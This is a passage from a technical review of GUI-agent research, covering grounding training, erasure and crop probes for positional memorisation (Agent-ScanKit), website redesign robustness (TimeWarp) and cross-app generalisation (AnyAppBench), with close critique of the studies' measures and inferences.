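GTA1 also differs from UI-TARS in its training data, not just its training method. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on 70,000 examples from five datasets, after discarding examples whose marked rectangle didn't match any element that a separate detector found. For each example, the model made eight guesses. A guess earned 1 if it fell inside the target's rectangle and 0 otherwise, and training made the guesses that scored above the group's average more likely. The new examples, the cleaning and the reward could each have improved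 the model's relational score.

The three models show a different progression on OSWorld-G, a set of grounding tasks on Linux screens that includes a category for understanding layout. Yang and colleagues list scores in that category of 41.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 62.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 62.7% for GTA1-7B. UI-TARS improved greatly on Qwen, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Layout tasks differ from relational instructions, but if interface training had damaged spatial understanding in general, UI-TARS should have struggled with both.

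### Retraining on altered pages

If models fail on zoomed or restyled pages because their training data included too few, training on such pages should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, using supervised fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. For an *m* × *n* weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *m* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *n*, and only *B* and *A* are trained. The rank, *r*, limits how complex the correction can be. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but its rank-8 correction has only 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 trainable parameters. Wang and colleagues used rank 8 and trained 0.042% of the model's parameters, or roughly three million.

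They compared three synthetic training sets of 6,500 examples each: one with restyled pages, one with zoomed pages and smaller text, and one with all the changes. They also trained on about 25,000 synthetic examples and, separately, on 25,000 examples from real datasets. The table gives each version's accuracy on the original pages, averaged over both kinds of instruction, and how many points it lost when the page was zoomed.

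| Training of UI-TARS-1.5 | Original pages | Zoom loss, direct | Zoom loss, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500, restyled | 63.1% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500, zoomed and smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500, all changes | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000, all changes, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000, all changes, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000, real data | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

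Wang and colleagues report that every version got worse and that more data made the decline larger, but most of the averages hardly changed. The untrained UI-TARS scored 63.0% in their main comparison and 63.3% in this one, so differences of 0.2 to 0.4 points may mean nothing. Scores fell further in some individual conditions. For example, training on zoomed pages and smaller text lowered the score on direct instructions without reasoning by about 3.3 points.

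Training for three passes over the 25,000 synthetic examples caused the clearest harm. Accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2%, and a desktop score on ScreenSpot-v2 fell by about 6 points. A single pass over what appears to be the same set did much less damage, so repetition may have mattered more than the amount of data.

The zoom losses stayed between 5.4 and 6.0 points in every version, whether or not the training data contained zoomed pages, so retraining seems to have barely changed the model's sensitivity to zoom. These losses don't support Wang and colleagues' further suggestion that the model overfitted to the synthetic changes, losing most on the kinds of page it had trained on.

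The altered pages are hard to blame for the failure, because training on real data brought no improvement either. The real data came from the same five datasets that Yang and colleagues used to turn UI-TARS into GTA1. GTA1 averages 79.3% on the original pages, 16 points above UI-TARS, while the version that Wang and colleagues trained on real data scored 62.9%. This difference is some of the better evidence for Wang and colleagues' view that a click reward works better than supervised training, although GTA1 also had nearly three times as many examples and cleaner labels.

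A training recipe that gains nothing from useful real data is a poor test of whether varied synthetic data could help. Rank 8 may have been too restrictive, or a small supervised update may have been the wrong method for a model with so much earlier training. Wang and colleagues say only that the default recipe doesn't fix these failures, and they don't rule out that other training could. Repeating the comparison with a higher rank, or with GTA1's click reward, would show whether altered pages add anything once the recipe works.

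Other projects have had better results with synthetic or varied pages. Ishmam and Marino improved agents by training them on several designs of the same websites. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) generated 29 artificial web environments with more than 11,000 verified runs, and found that agents kept improving as the amount of synthetic data grew. Its main test measured success on web tasks rather than resistance to zooming or restyling, so it shows that synthetic pages can teach useful skills, but not that they remove shortcuts.

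## Erasing the target button: the Agent-ScanKit experiment

A zoomed page still shows the target, so an agent can find it by its label. A stricter test is to remove the target and see whether the agent still clicks the same place, as it would if it had memorised the button's position.

Cheng and colleagues built Agent-ScanKit around this idea. They posted the study on 1 October 2025 and revised it twice by 3 October.

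Cheng and colleagues first ran 18 openly available agents on five sets of recorded phone, web and desktop tasks. UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a version of UI-TARS trained without reinforcement learning, got 89.6% of steps right on AndroidControl, a set of Android tasks, and 65.3% on GUI-Odyssey, whose tasks move between apps. It finished 55% of the AndroidControl tasks and 1% of the GUI-Odyssey tasks. Cheng and colleagues take such drops as a sign that agents are tied to their training data. But much of the fall in finished tasks comes from errors compounding over many steps. An average GUI-Odyssey task has about 15 steps, so 65.3% accuracy per step leaves about a 0.2% chance of finishing. Compounding doesn't explain the lower accuracy per step, which the probes are used to investigate.

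### The probes

Each probe changes the agent's input on a recorded step. The input is normally a screenshot and an instruction for that step, such as "click the search icon".

| Probe | What changes | Result that would suggest memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Black patch | A 50-pixel black block covers the target | The agent clicks the same place |
| Erasure | Software fills in the target from the neighbouring pixels | The agent clicks the same place |
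| Crop | The agent sees only the quarter of the screen with the target, enlarged to full size | The agent can no longer find the target |
| Missing word | Empty brackets replace the first word of the instruction | The agent gets the step wrong |
| Swapped instruction | "Click the Amazon APP" replaces the instruction | The agent carries on as before |
| Withheld input | The agent gets only the screen or only the instruction | The agent still chooses the right action |

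The main measure is sensitivity, the average drop in accuracy:

Δ = E[Acc(π(*s*, *g*)) − Acc(π(*P*(*s*), *g*))]

Here π is the agent, *s* the screenshot, *g* the instruction and *P* the alteration. Acc is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues tested each agent only on steps it had answered correctly before the alteration, so the first term is always 1, and Δ is the share of those steps that it got wrong afterward. When the alteration removes the target, the original click still counts as correct, so a small Δ means that the agent usually clicked where the target had been.

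A second measure, visual memory consistency, compares the agent's click on the altered screen, *pᵢ*′, with its own earlier click, *pᵢ*:

VMC = (1/*N*) Σ 1(‖*pᵢ*′ − *pᵢ*‖ ≤ 50 pixels)

The term after the sum is 1 if the two clicks are within 50 pixels of each other and 0 if not, so VMC is the share of clicks that stayed within that distance. The accuracy measure is looser, accepting any click within 14% of the screen from the recorded one, or about 150 pixels sideways on a phone screenshot 1,080 pixels wide. An agent could move to a neighbouring button and still count as correct.

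### Where the agents clicked

Cheng and colleagues ran the picture probes on 11 agents with seven or eight billion parameters. These six show the range of results. Losses are in percentage points, and "same place" means VMC.

| Agent | Loss, black patch | Loss, erased | Same place, erased | Loss, cropped | Same place, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 | 1.8 | 97.2% | 47.0 | 0.7% |
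| OS-Genesis-8B | 7.4 | 7.7 | 98.7% | 96.2 | 95.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 34.0 | 33.8 | 60.9% | 36.5 | 1.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6 | 37.0 | 54.2% | 44.6 | 0.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 43.5 | 41.0 | 54.8% | 38.9 | 0.4% |
| OS-ATLAS-Pro-7B | 44.8 | 42.6 | 39.1% | 40.5 | 0.7% |

Aguvis and OS-Genesis clicked almost exactly where the erased button had been. OS-ATLAS and GUI-Owl changed their behavior much more often, but they seldom stopped. Of the 42.6 points that OS-ATLAS lost, only 8.5 came from choosing another kind of action. The other 34 or so came from clicking elsewhere on the screen.

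Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agents depend heavily on spatial memory. The crop results make the simplest version of that claim, that the agents memorise coordinates, hard to accept. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the lower right quarter of the screen starts at (500, 500). Enlarging that quarter to fill the screen makes this point the origin and doubles every distance from it, so a target at (700, 600) moves to (400, 200). An agent that had memorised the old coordinates would click 500 units away, far outside the 140 units that the accuracy measure allows.

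After a crop, OS-Genesis-8B clicked the old coordinates on nearly every screen, and the seven-billion-parameter version did so on 86%. The other nine agents did so less than 6% of the time. Even Aguvis almost never did, although it almost always clicked the empty spot after an erasure. So those nine agents weren't following a rule like "click (700, 600)" regardless of the picture.

Their losses on cropped screens, between 36 and 62 points, must mostly have another cause. A crop can cut through the target or remove the heading that shows which of several "Edit" buttons the instruction refers to. Cropping can also help. *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) reported gains of more than 28% on ScreenSpot-Pro from letting two large models zoom in on parts of the screen, and *BAMI* (2026) improved grounding by cropping in several stages. But both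 methods choose the region according to what they are looking for, and they help most with tiny targets on large screens. Cropping a phone screen to a fixed quarter has less potential benefit and removes more useful context.

### Did OS-Genesis memorise the screens?

The OS-Genesis agents may have had a source of coordinates other than memory, although they look like the clearest case of memorisation. *OS-Genesis* (2024), the paper that introduced them, describes training them on screenshots together with accessibility trees that listed the position of each visible element. It also describes supplying the tree when testing on AndroidControl.

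Cheng and colleagues used each developer's official prompts but don't mention altering a tree. If they supplied the tree too and altered only the picture, the agent could have read the button's old position from the text. It would then have clicked the same coordinates whether the button was erased or the screen was cropped, as both OS-Genesis agents did.

The ordinary benchmark scores are compatible with this. Given step-by-step instructions, OS-Genesis-8B placed 54.0% of its clicks correctly on AndroidControl and 2.1% on GUI-Odyssey. That gap could arise if the agent had a tree to read only in the AndroidControl test, or if it had learned little beyond the apps in AndroidControl. Running the probe again with the tree removed, or with the target's line deleted from it, would settle the question.

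### Other reasons to click an empty spot

In the erasure test, an agent that gives the same answer after the target button is erased is taken to be answering from memory. But several other things in the input might point to the same answer, and the inference holds only if none of them do.

An agent looking for a missing button may notice the black patch and click it. Erasure removes this clue. GUI-R1 lost 15.6 points with the patch and 37.0 with the erasure, so the patch probably guided some of its clicks. But eight of the 11 agents lost more with the patch, so the clue can't account for most of the results.

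Neither probe guarantees that the whole target disappeared. Both altered about 50 pixels, less than 5% of the width of a 1,080-pixel phone screenshot, and many buttons are wider than that. Part of the label or outline could have survived, and clicking what remained would be correct behaviour. It is also odd that Aguvis lost 13.3 points under the black patch when 99.5% of its clicks were within 50 pixels of its earlier, correct ones. Many of those earlier clicks would have to have been close to the edge of the accepted area for that to happen.

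An agent can also locate an erased button from its surroundings. If the 5 were erased from a phone keypad, a person asked to press 5 would still press the gap in the middle, without having memorised any coordinates. The crop helps separate these explanations because it moves the gap along with its surroundings. The nine agents' behaviour under the crop fits the use of surroundings better than the use of fixed coordinates. But an agent might also have memorised a whole layout from one app, including the button's place in it, and the crop can't distinguish that from sensible inference based on the surroundings. Erasing the target and then shifting the whole screen would test for fixed coordinates more cleanly, since an agent that uses the surroundings would click the gap in its new place.

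Cheng and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-7B-SFT without the screenshot, which removes the target's surroundings as well as the target. With neither the screenshot nor the step instruction, the model chose the right kind of action on 39.7% of steps and got the whole step right on 15.1%. When it chose to click, it hit the accepted area about 38% of the time. That area, a circle with a radius of 14%, covers only about 6% of the screen, so a single fixed guess would do much worse if targets were evenly spread. Targets are unevenly spread, so a guess near a popular spot would score above 6%. Still, this is better evidence of stored positions than a click on an erased button, because there was no image to reveal the answer. Adding the screenshot with the target blacked out raised the share of correct steps to 53.8%, so most of the clicks that persisted after the target was erased also depended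 on something visible.

### An agent that cannot answer "not there"

The study's shared list of actions includes clicking, scrolling, typing, going back, waiting and declaring the task complete, but it has no action for reporting that a target is missing. An agent told to click a button that isn't there may click the most likely place simply because every available action is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues partly address this with a "reflection score", the share of altered screens on which the agent goes back, goes to the home screen, waits or declares the task complete. With the target erased, AgentCPM-GUI-8B scored highest, at 12.6%, and Aguvis scored 0.03%. Scrolling doesn't count towards the score, although it is a reasonable way to look for a missing button.

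A high score doesn't prove that an agent noticed the target was missing, either. AgentCPM-GUI chose one of these actions on 13.7% of cropped screens, where the target was still visible, and OS-ATLAS chose them more often after cropping (12.3%) than after erasure (7.5%). Both agents may have been reacting to the screen's odd appearance rather than to a missing target.

A fairer test would let the agent decline. *EchoPath* (2026), a system that replays earlier tasks from memory, uses a grounding prompt that requires the model to return coordinates only if it can clearly see the target, and otherwise to report that it has not located it. If an agent kept clicking where erased buttons had been despite having that option, the evidence of memorisation would be stronger. A fine-tuned agent might ignore the option, though, if its training never included such an answer.

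### Steps the agent had already got right

None of the probes addresses how the steps were chosen. The experiment includes only steps the agent first answered correctly, which makes sense because an agent that never found a button can't lose it. But these steps can only stay correct or go wrong, so any random variation counts as loss. Here too, a repeat run would give a baseline. Erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere on the screen would show how much of the loss comes from editing the screen at all.

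The selection also gives each agent a different test. With step-by-step instructions, OS-Genesis-8B got 44.6% of AndroidControl steps right and OS-ATLAS-Pro-7B got 77.2%. If the weaker agent succeeded mainly on simple screens with buttons in standard places, the erased buttons in its test would have been easier to guess. The gap between losses of 7.7 and 42.6 points therefore reflects differences in both the agents and their test steps.

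### What the words alone give away

The instruction probes, which used steps where the agent types text or opens an app, gave similarly ambiguous results. Removing the first word rarely changed the kind of action but often made the text wrong. GUI-Owl lost 5.0 points on the kind of action and 57.7 on the whole step. Some of that drop may be due to strict marking, because the text had to match exactly.

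After the swap to "Click the Amazon APP", GUI-Owl lost 97.7 points, so it nearly always abandoned the original action. Aguvis lost only 6.6. Cheng and colleagues interpret such low losses as reliance on visual memory. But the step-by-step version of AndroidControl, as *OS-Genesis* describes it, also gives the agent the overall goal. A search phrase isn't usually on the screen before the agent types it, so Aguvis probably took the text from the goal and ignored a step that made no sense.

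In the withheld-input probe, UI-TARS-1.5-7B still chose "wait" correctly 97.8% of the time and "complete" 98.9% of the time without seeing the screen. AgentCPM-GUI scored 99.3% and 94.8%. A fixed habit of answering "wait" can't explain these results, because both agents also got "complete" right. Other agents behaved differently. GUI-Owl never predicted "wait" from the instruction alone, and Aguvis almost never predicted "complete".

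Cheng and colleagues call this an "action shortcut". But if the instruction is something like "wait for the page to load", the agent needs only the text to choose the right action. The result is a stronger criticism of the test data than of the agents, because a benchmark that spells out when to wait can't test whether an agent recognises a loading screen. In ordinary use, the agent gets a goal and has to decide for itself when the task is finished.

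### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

Cheng and colleagues find that agents trained with reinforcement learning, especially those that reason in writing before acting, rely less on memory and more often react to a missing target. They also find that these agents overreact when the screen is cropped, and that neither reinforcement learning nor a larger model reliably improves reasoning.

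The erasure results give limited support to the favourable part. The five agents trained with reinforcement learning lost between 27.2 and 41.0 points, while the six without it lost between 1.8 and 42.6. The closest comparison is between two versions of UI-TARS built on Qwen2-VL-7B, one of which had additional direct preference optimisation, which the study counts as reinforcement learning. The extra training made almost no difference. The optimised version lost 31.8 points and clicked the same place 60.6% of the time, compared with 33.8 points and 60.9% for the other version.

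Written reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In one example, GUI-Owl's reasoning led it to click the target when it was blacked out, and to explore other parts of the screen when it was erased. Cheng's team still considers written reasoning essential to progress. This conflicts with an earlier version of *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?* (2026), which found that general models with reasoning usually did only marginally better than those without it, and sometimes worse.

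All 18 agents had already had some kind of interface training, so the study can't show whether that training caused them to click where a button had been erased. GUI-R1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If that base model clicked the erased spots just as often, the tendency probably came from its earlier training, or from ordinary inference about where buttons belong.

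## One website in six designs: the TimeWarp experiment

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Ishmam and Marino tested the same models before and after fine-tuning, on websites whose design changed while their content stayed the same. The fine-tuned models took accessibility trees as input rather than screenshots, so those results apply to visual agents only by analogy. Ishmam and Marino also tested visual agents but did not train them on the sites.

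### Three sites, six designs

The benchmark has an encyclopedia built from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site built from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million products collected from Amazon. Each site can show the same content in six interchangeable designs. Five imitate successive periods of the web. For the encyclopedia, these range from Wikipedia's look in 2001 to that of 2023–25. The sixth is minimal and belongs to no period.

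Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals and used each one in all six designs, for a total of 1,386 tasks. One goal asks how many sound bars the shop sells for under $150. Another asks which vegetables the encyclopedia lists as sources of vitamin K, and whether the shop has them. They used 128 goals for training and 103 for testing.

The designs differ in more than colour and position. In the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles. In design five of the news site, the user has to click an icon before searching, and in design five of the shop, advertisements pop up. The average shop page has four interactive elements in one design and 35 in another. An agent could therefore fail on a new design because a button has moved, a step has been added, a feature is missing or the page is cluttered. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) separates some of these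 causes on simulated screens. One set changes the icons, another the names, another the positions, and another adds clutter, while the task structure stays the same.

People completed 100 of the 103 test goals (97.1%) in every design. This suggests that the redesigns don't make the goals harder for a person, but the procedure made equal scores likely. Participants first tried each task in one randomly chosen design. They then repeated only the tasks they had got wrong, and some of the harder ones they had got right, in all six designs. The remaining tasks apparently counted as solved in every design.

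### Visual and text input before training

The table shows each untrained model's lowest and highest success rates across the six designs. HTML is the page's source code.

| Model | HTML | Set-of-marks | Plain screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 20.4–27.8% | 2.6–21.4% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 10.4–15.2% | 1.3–12.3% | 0.0–1.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6–19.7% | 7.4–14.8% | 8.1–10.7% |

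Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by 18.8 points with set-of-marks and by 7.4 with HTML. Input type alone doesn't explain how much a model varies, because Gemma varied by only 7.4 points with set-of-marks, though its average was almost the same as Qwen's (11.0% and 11.9%).

Qwen's set-of-marks scores on designs one to six were 2.6%, 4.5%, 7.8%, 21.4%, 14.2% and 21.0%. Qwen may have done best on design four partly because it imitates Wikipedia as it looked from 2005 to 2022 and Amazon from 2015 to 2025, which are probably the versions most common in the model's training data. But Qwen did almost as well on the minimal sixth design, so simplicity seems to matter too.

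A visual agent also sees less of the page. Its screenshot covers 1,280 by 720 pixels, while the text inputs include elements further down. Ishmam and Marino found that several models, particularly visual ones, missed the search box at the bottom of the encyclopedia's oldest design and clicked on things that weren't clickable. An agent that doesn't scroll far enough would miss the box even if it had never memorised a layout.

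The plain-screenshot scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle redesigns. Agents in this benchmark click an element by giving its ID number and can't click at coordinates. HTML, the accessibility tree and the set-of-marks all show the IDs, but the plain screenshot apparently doesn't. An agent with only the screenshot would have to guess the number or limit itself to scrolling, opening web addresses and sending an answer.

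Gemma's low but steady screenshot scores may have the same cause. A model could guess the answers to some goals, such as whether a Wii U microphone works with the older Wii (it doesn't). Lucky guesses would be about equally common in every design, so a steady score needn't mean that the model handled the design changes well.

### Turning one plan into six recordings

To fine-tune an agent on several designs, developers need recordings of each goal being completed on each design. Making them by hand would mean completing every goal six times. With Ishmam and Marino's method, TimeTraj, a person corrects one plan per goal, and a stronger model uses it to make the recordings.

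1. Several language models receive the goal and its correct answer and draft a plan.
2. A person works through the goal on one design and adds checkpoints to the plan. The plan must not depend on the design, so it can include typing "Biology" into the search box but not where the box is.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5 follows the plan on all six designs. At each step it writes its reasoning, an updated plan, notes to remember and one action.
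4. An automatic check compares the final answer with the correct one, and the program discards failed runs.

With human corrections, GPT-5 succeeded on 757 of the 768 training tasks (128 goals in six designs). In a small trial without them, it succeeded on 60–70%. Missing recordings would do disproportionate harm, because most would come from the designs where GPT-5 fails most often. An agent trained on the rest would see too little of those designs and do poorly on them too.

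Correcting the plan takes people fairly little time. In a timed sample of 20 goals, it took 27 seconds per goal, compared with nearly two minutes for ordinary recording.

### Training on one design

Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B, a text model, on the recordings from design 1 alone, design 5 alone, and designs 1 to 5 together. These are its success rates.

| Training | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
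|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design made the model one point better on that design and 9.1 points worse on design 5. Each score comes from 103 goals tried three times, so its standard error is at least two points. The loss is probably real, but the gain could easily be noise.

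Training on design 5 had nearly the opposite effect. The model gained 1.3 points on design 5 and lost 8.4 on design 1. The losses in both directions are relative to the untrained model's scores on the same designs, which suggests that the model learned something specific to the design it was trained on, and not just that the newer designs are harder.

A model that reads an accessibility tree can learn shortcuts even if it doesn't use coordinates. The element ID numbers in TimeWarp run in order down the page. If the search box were element 23 on every page of one design, the model could learn to type into element 23, much as a visual agent could learn to click the lower right corner. After a redesign, element 23 would be something else.

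The model could also learn a fixed sequence of steps. Typing a search immediately works on most designs but not on design 5 of the news site, which has a search icon. Text models trained only on the actions from design 6 finished about 5% of the news tasks on design 5, compared with more than 20% on the other designs. Ishmam and Marino don't report how many failures came from a wrong ID and how many from a missing step.

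The other two models were less consistent. Llama-3.1 8B finished at most about 1% of the tasks before training. After training on design 1, it scored 18.1% on that design and 7.1% on design 5. After training on design 5, it scored between 13.6% and 16.5% on every design, so nearly everything it learned carried over to the other designs.

After training on design 1, Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a version of Qwen that reasons at length before answering, lost 14.5 points on that design and 15.2 points on design 5. The loss on the design it trained on looks more like general damage to the model's skills than the effect of a shortcut.

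Nobody has yet repeated this part of the experiment with visual agents in TimeWarp, though the material to do so exists in GPT-5's recordings, which include the screenshot and set-of-marks for each step.

### Training on five designs

Training on designs 1 to 5 raised Qwen-3 4B's average score on those designs from 19.9% to 31.2%. Its score on the unseen sixth design rose from 23.0% to 29.7%, a gain a little over half as large.

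The five-design model also had more recordings to learn from. With 128 training goals, one design supplies at most 128 recordings and five supply up to 640. Ishmam and Marino don't mention using equal numbers of recordings for the two models, and they found elsewhere that scores rose roughly in line with the amount of multi-design data. The extra recordings could therefore explain some or all of the gain. A fairer comparison would give both models 128 recordings, with the five-design model's spread across the five designs.

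Whether more data and designs helped depended on the training method. When Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on actions alone, it averaged 19.5% after learning from design 6 and 18.5% after learning from all six designs. Both scores are slightly below the 20.4% it scored before this training.

The improvement on the sixth design also varied by model. Llama reached 26.2%, well above its scores after training on design 1 (11.7%) or design 5 (16.5%). Qwen-3 4B Thinking reached 27.9%, below its untrained score of 29.5%. The sixth design is an easy held-out test because it is uncluttered and the untrained Qwen-3 4B did best on it. Holding out design 5, which has advertisements and a search icon, would be a harder test.

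Wang and colleagues compare training on fixed screenshots to training a robot in a simulator whose appearance never changes, but they got no benefit from training on varied pages. Their use of LoRA at rank 8 may be part of the reason, since LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16 did much worse than full fine-tuning in TimeWarp.

Ishmam and Marino also offer a theoretical argument that variety matters separately from quantity. Suppose that designs are drawn at random from some larger population, and that the model trains on *k* of them with *M* recorded steps from each. Then, with high probability,

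loss on a new design ≤ training loss + *B*√(*C*/2*kM*) + *B*√(*C*/2*k*)

Here *B* is the largest possible loss on one step, and *C* grows with the size of the model and the confidence required. Adding more steps from the same design shrinks only the middle term. The last term depends only on the number of designs, and going from one design to five cuts it by about 55%.

The formula is sound, but it can't predict a score. For a model with four billion parameters of 16 bits each, *C* is about 44 billion, so the last term falls below *B* only after more than 20 billion designs. With fewer designs, any loss is consistent with the formula. The proof also assumes that designs are drawn independently, but real designs build on earlier ones.

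Ishmam and Marino also measured consistency with what they call a flip rate, the share of goals that a model solved in at least one design and failed in at least one other. It fell from 75.3% for the untrained Qwen-3 4B to 63.8% after training on all six designs. Because the rate compares six results for each goal, it will usually be much higher than a rate based on pairs. Some of the flips must also be due to chance, and comparing the three runs on each design would show how many.

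### Why plans, memory and reasoning helped

Ordinary behaviour cloning trains the model only on the recorded action *a*. Ishmam and Marino's version trains it on everything GPT-5 wrote at that step: the reasoning *c*, the plan *p*, the notes *m* and then the action. With *h* standing for everything the model is given at that step, the loss is

−log π(*c* | *h*) − log π(*p* | *h*, *c*) − log π(*m* | *h*, *c*, *p*) − log π(*a* | *h*, *c*, *p*, *m*)

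The model learns to write its reasons first, then choose an action based on them. TimeWarp tested the parts separately with Qwen-3 4B on design 6.

| Trained to write | All tasks | News | Tasks across several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 23.3% | 42.4% | 21.7% |
| Actions and reasoning | 25.9% | 31.8% | 40.6% |
| Actions and memory | 25.2% | 40.9% | 36.2% |
| Actions and plan | 29.5% | 45.5% | 34.8% |
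| Actions, plan and memory | 35.9% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
| All four | 38.5% | 47.0% | 49.3% |

The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's main comparison gives 16.5%, not 23.3%, for a model trained only on actions from all six designs and tested on design 6. The full method added 22 points if the starting figure is 16.5%, or 15 points if it is 23.3%.

Tasks across several sites improved most, probably because they depend on memory. At each step, the model sees the current page and its own earlier outputs, but not the earlier pages. If those outputs contain only clicks and typed text, the model loses any fact it read on an earlier page. In one news task, the model has to find which of two plane crashes killed more people. The untrained Thinking model picked the crash whose headline gave a number of deaths, without opening either article. After training, it planned to open the first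 article, write down the number of deaths, and then look up the second.

Training on actions alone can also damage a model's existing skills. The test requires every agent to reason, plan and keep notes, and a model trained to write only actions may become worse at all three. Qwen-3 4B Thinking fell from 28.8% to 8.6% after action-only training on design 6.

Written reasons might also make shortcuts less useful. "Use the search box" applies in every design, and a model that writes this before acting has a description of what to look for. The comparison of parts doesn't test this, because the models were tested on design 6, which their training apparently included. Good reasons also don't guarantee good actions. In one run, an agent wrote that it had found exactly one article on Morocco from 2009, then told the user "Two".

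### Learning a new design after an old one

Redesigns arrive one at a time, so a developer might want to update an agent with recordings of only the latest design. Ishmam and Marino tried this with Qwen-3 4B and Llama, training each model for one pass on design 6 and then one pass on design 1. Both models' scores on design 6 dropped significantly after the training on design 1.

This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Liu and colleagues also saw it in visual agents when they trained on phone, desktop and web data in turn. *CGL* (2026), a study of agents that learn new kinds of app one after another, attributes the forgetting to the large updates of supervised fine-tuning, which pull the model's weights towards the new task and distort earlier learning.

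Training on old and new designs together seems to avoid much of the problem, since the model trained on designs 1 to 5 scored about the same on all of them. TimeTraj makes this fairly easy because it can reuse the old plans to produce recordings of a new design, as long as the site still offers the same functions.

Ishmam and Marino trained both models on WebArena-Lite, an older set of tasks on other websites, before training them on the TimeWarp recordings. Both scored lower on design 6 than models trained on TimeWarp alone. Forgetting the TimeWarp designs can't explain the lower scores, because the models learned those designs last.

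## The same task in a different app: the AnyAppBench experiment

AndroidWorld, the standard test of agents on live Android phones, has 116 tasks in 20 apps. One program randomly fills in details such as names and dates, and another checks the phone afterwards to see whether the task is done. Scores have risen quickly. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) compiles results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 30.6% of the tasks, Gemini-3-Pro 60.3%, and MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained on interfaces, 70.7%. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% by 9 November 2026. The paper's own system, which divides each task among several language models, averaged 98.0% on versions of the tasks that had not been used in development. The best single model on the leaderboard scored 80.2%, and people score about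 80%.

These scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Coati* (2026) compares several systems under identical conditions and reports 77.6% for Artemis, a Google system listed at 99.1%. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran FinalRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 on two sets of AndroidWorld tasks. It scored 66% and 68%, compared with its listed 97.4%.

Even a reliable 100% on AndroidWorld would be weak evidence of how well an agent handles other apps. Developers can train on variations of AndroidWorld's tasks, and according to a leaderboard note, the developers of one system that scored 100% did so. Another benchmark can show whether the skill carries over, but its tasks usually differ as well as its apps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) lists scores for MAI-UI-235B of 76.7% on AndroidWorld and 39.7% on the MobileWorld benchmark. MobileWorld's tasks are longer and often involve several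 apps, so the tasks alone could explain the lower score.

In September 2026, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, introduced AnyAppBench, which keeps the task and changes only the app.

### One goal in several apps

AnyAppBench covers ten kinds of app: to-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars, text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks. Each kind has ten task templates, for example "set an alarm for 6:00 PM". Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new. Tran's team paired each template with every app of its kind, using 11 apps from AndroidWorld and 41 new ones, which gave 520 pairs.

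The instruction, starting state, step limit and condition for success are the same in every app. For the alarm task, the phone must end up with an enabled alarm at 6:00 PM, however the app stores it. Each app has its own program to check this. The team kept a pairing of task and app only if a person could finish the task using the same six basic actions as the agents, such as tapping, swiping and typing.

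"New" here means new to AndroidWorld. Tran and colleagues don't know which apps were in the agents' training data, so some of the 41 apps may have been familiar. The agents also received an accessibility tree with each screenshot, so they didn't have to rely on the image alone.

Switching apps changes more than Ishmam and Marino's redesigns did. Two calendar apps can differ in their labels, menus and the number of steps a task takes. In one case, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts, but in an app called Right Contact it entered the name and number and never completed the steps to save the contact and mark it as a favourite.

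### Which agents lost most

Tran and colleagues calculated a success rate for each app, averaged over tasks and runs, and then gave every app equal weight:

Δ = (1/41) Σ SR(new app) − (1/11) Σ SR(original app)

For the 11 agents that ran without a separate grounding model, the average success rate (SR) fell from 38.7% on the original apps to 27.3% on the new ones, a change (Δ) of −11.4 points. These are the results of eight agents on the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld.

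| Agent | Kind | Original apps | New apps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | General | 81.1% | 52.1% | −29.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 60.4% | 41.8% | −18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 38.4% | 25.3% | −13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 20.7% | 17.7% | −3.0 |
| UI Voyager-4B | Interface-trained | 53.9% | 28.6% | −25.3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Interface-trained | 42.5% | 28.8% | −13.7 |
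| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | Interface-trained | 33.7% | 24.7% | −9.0 |
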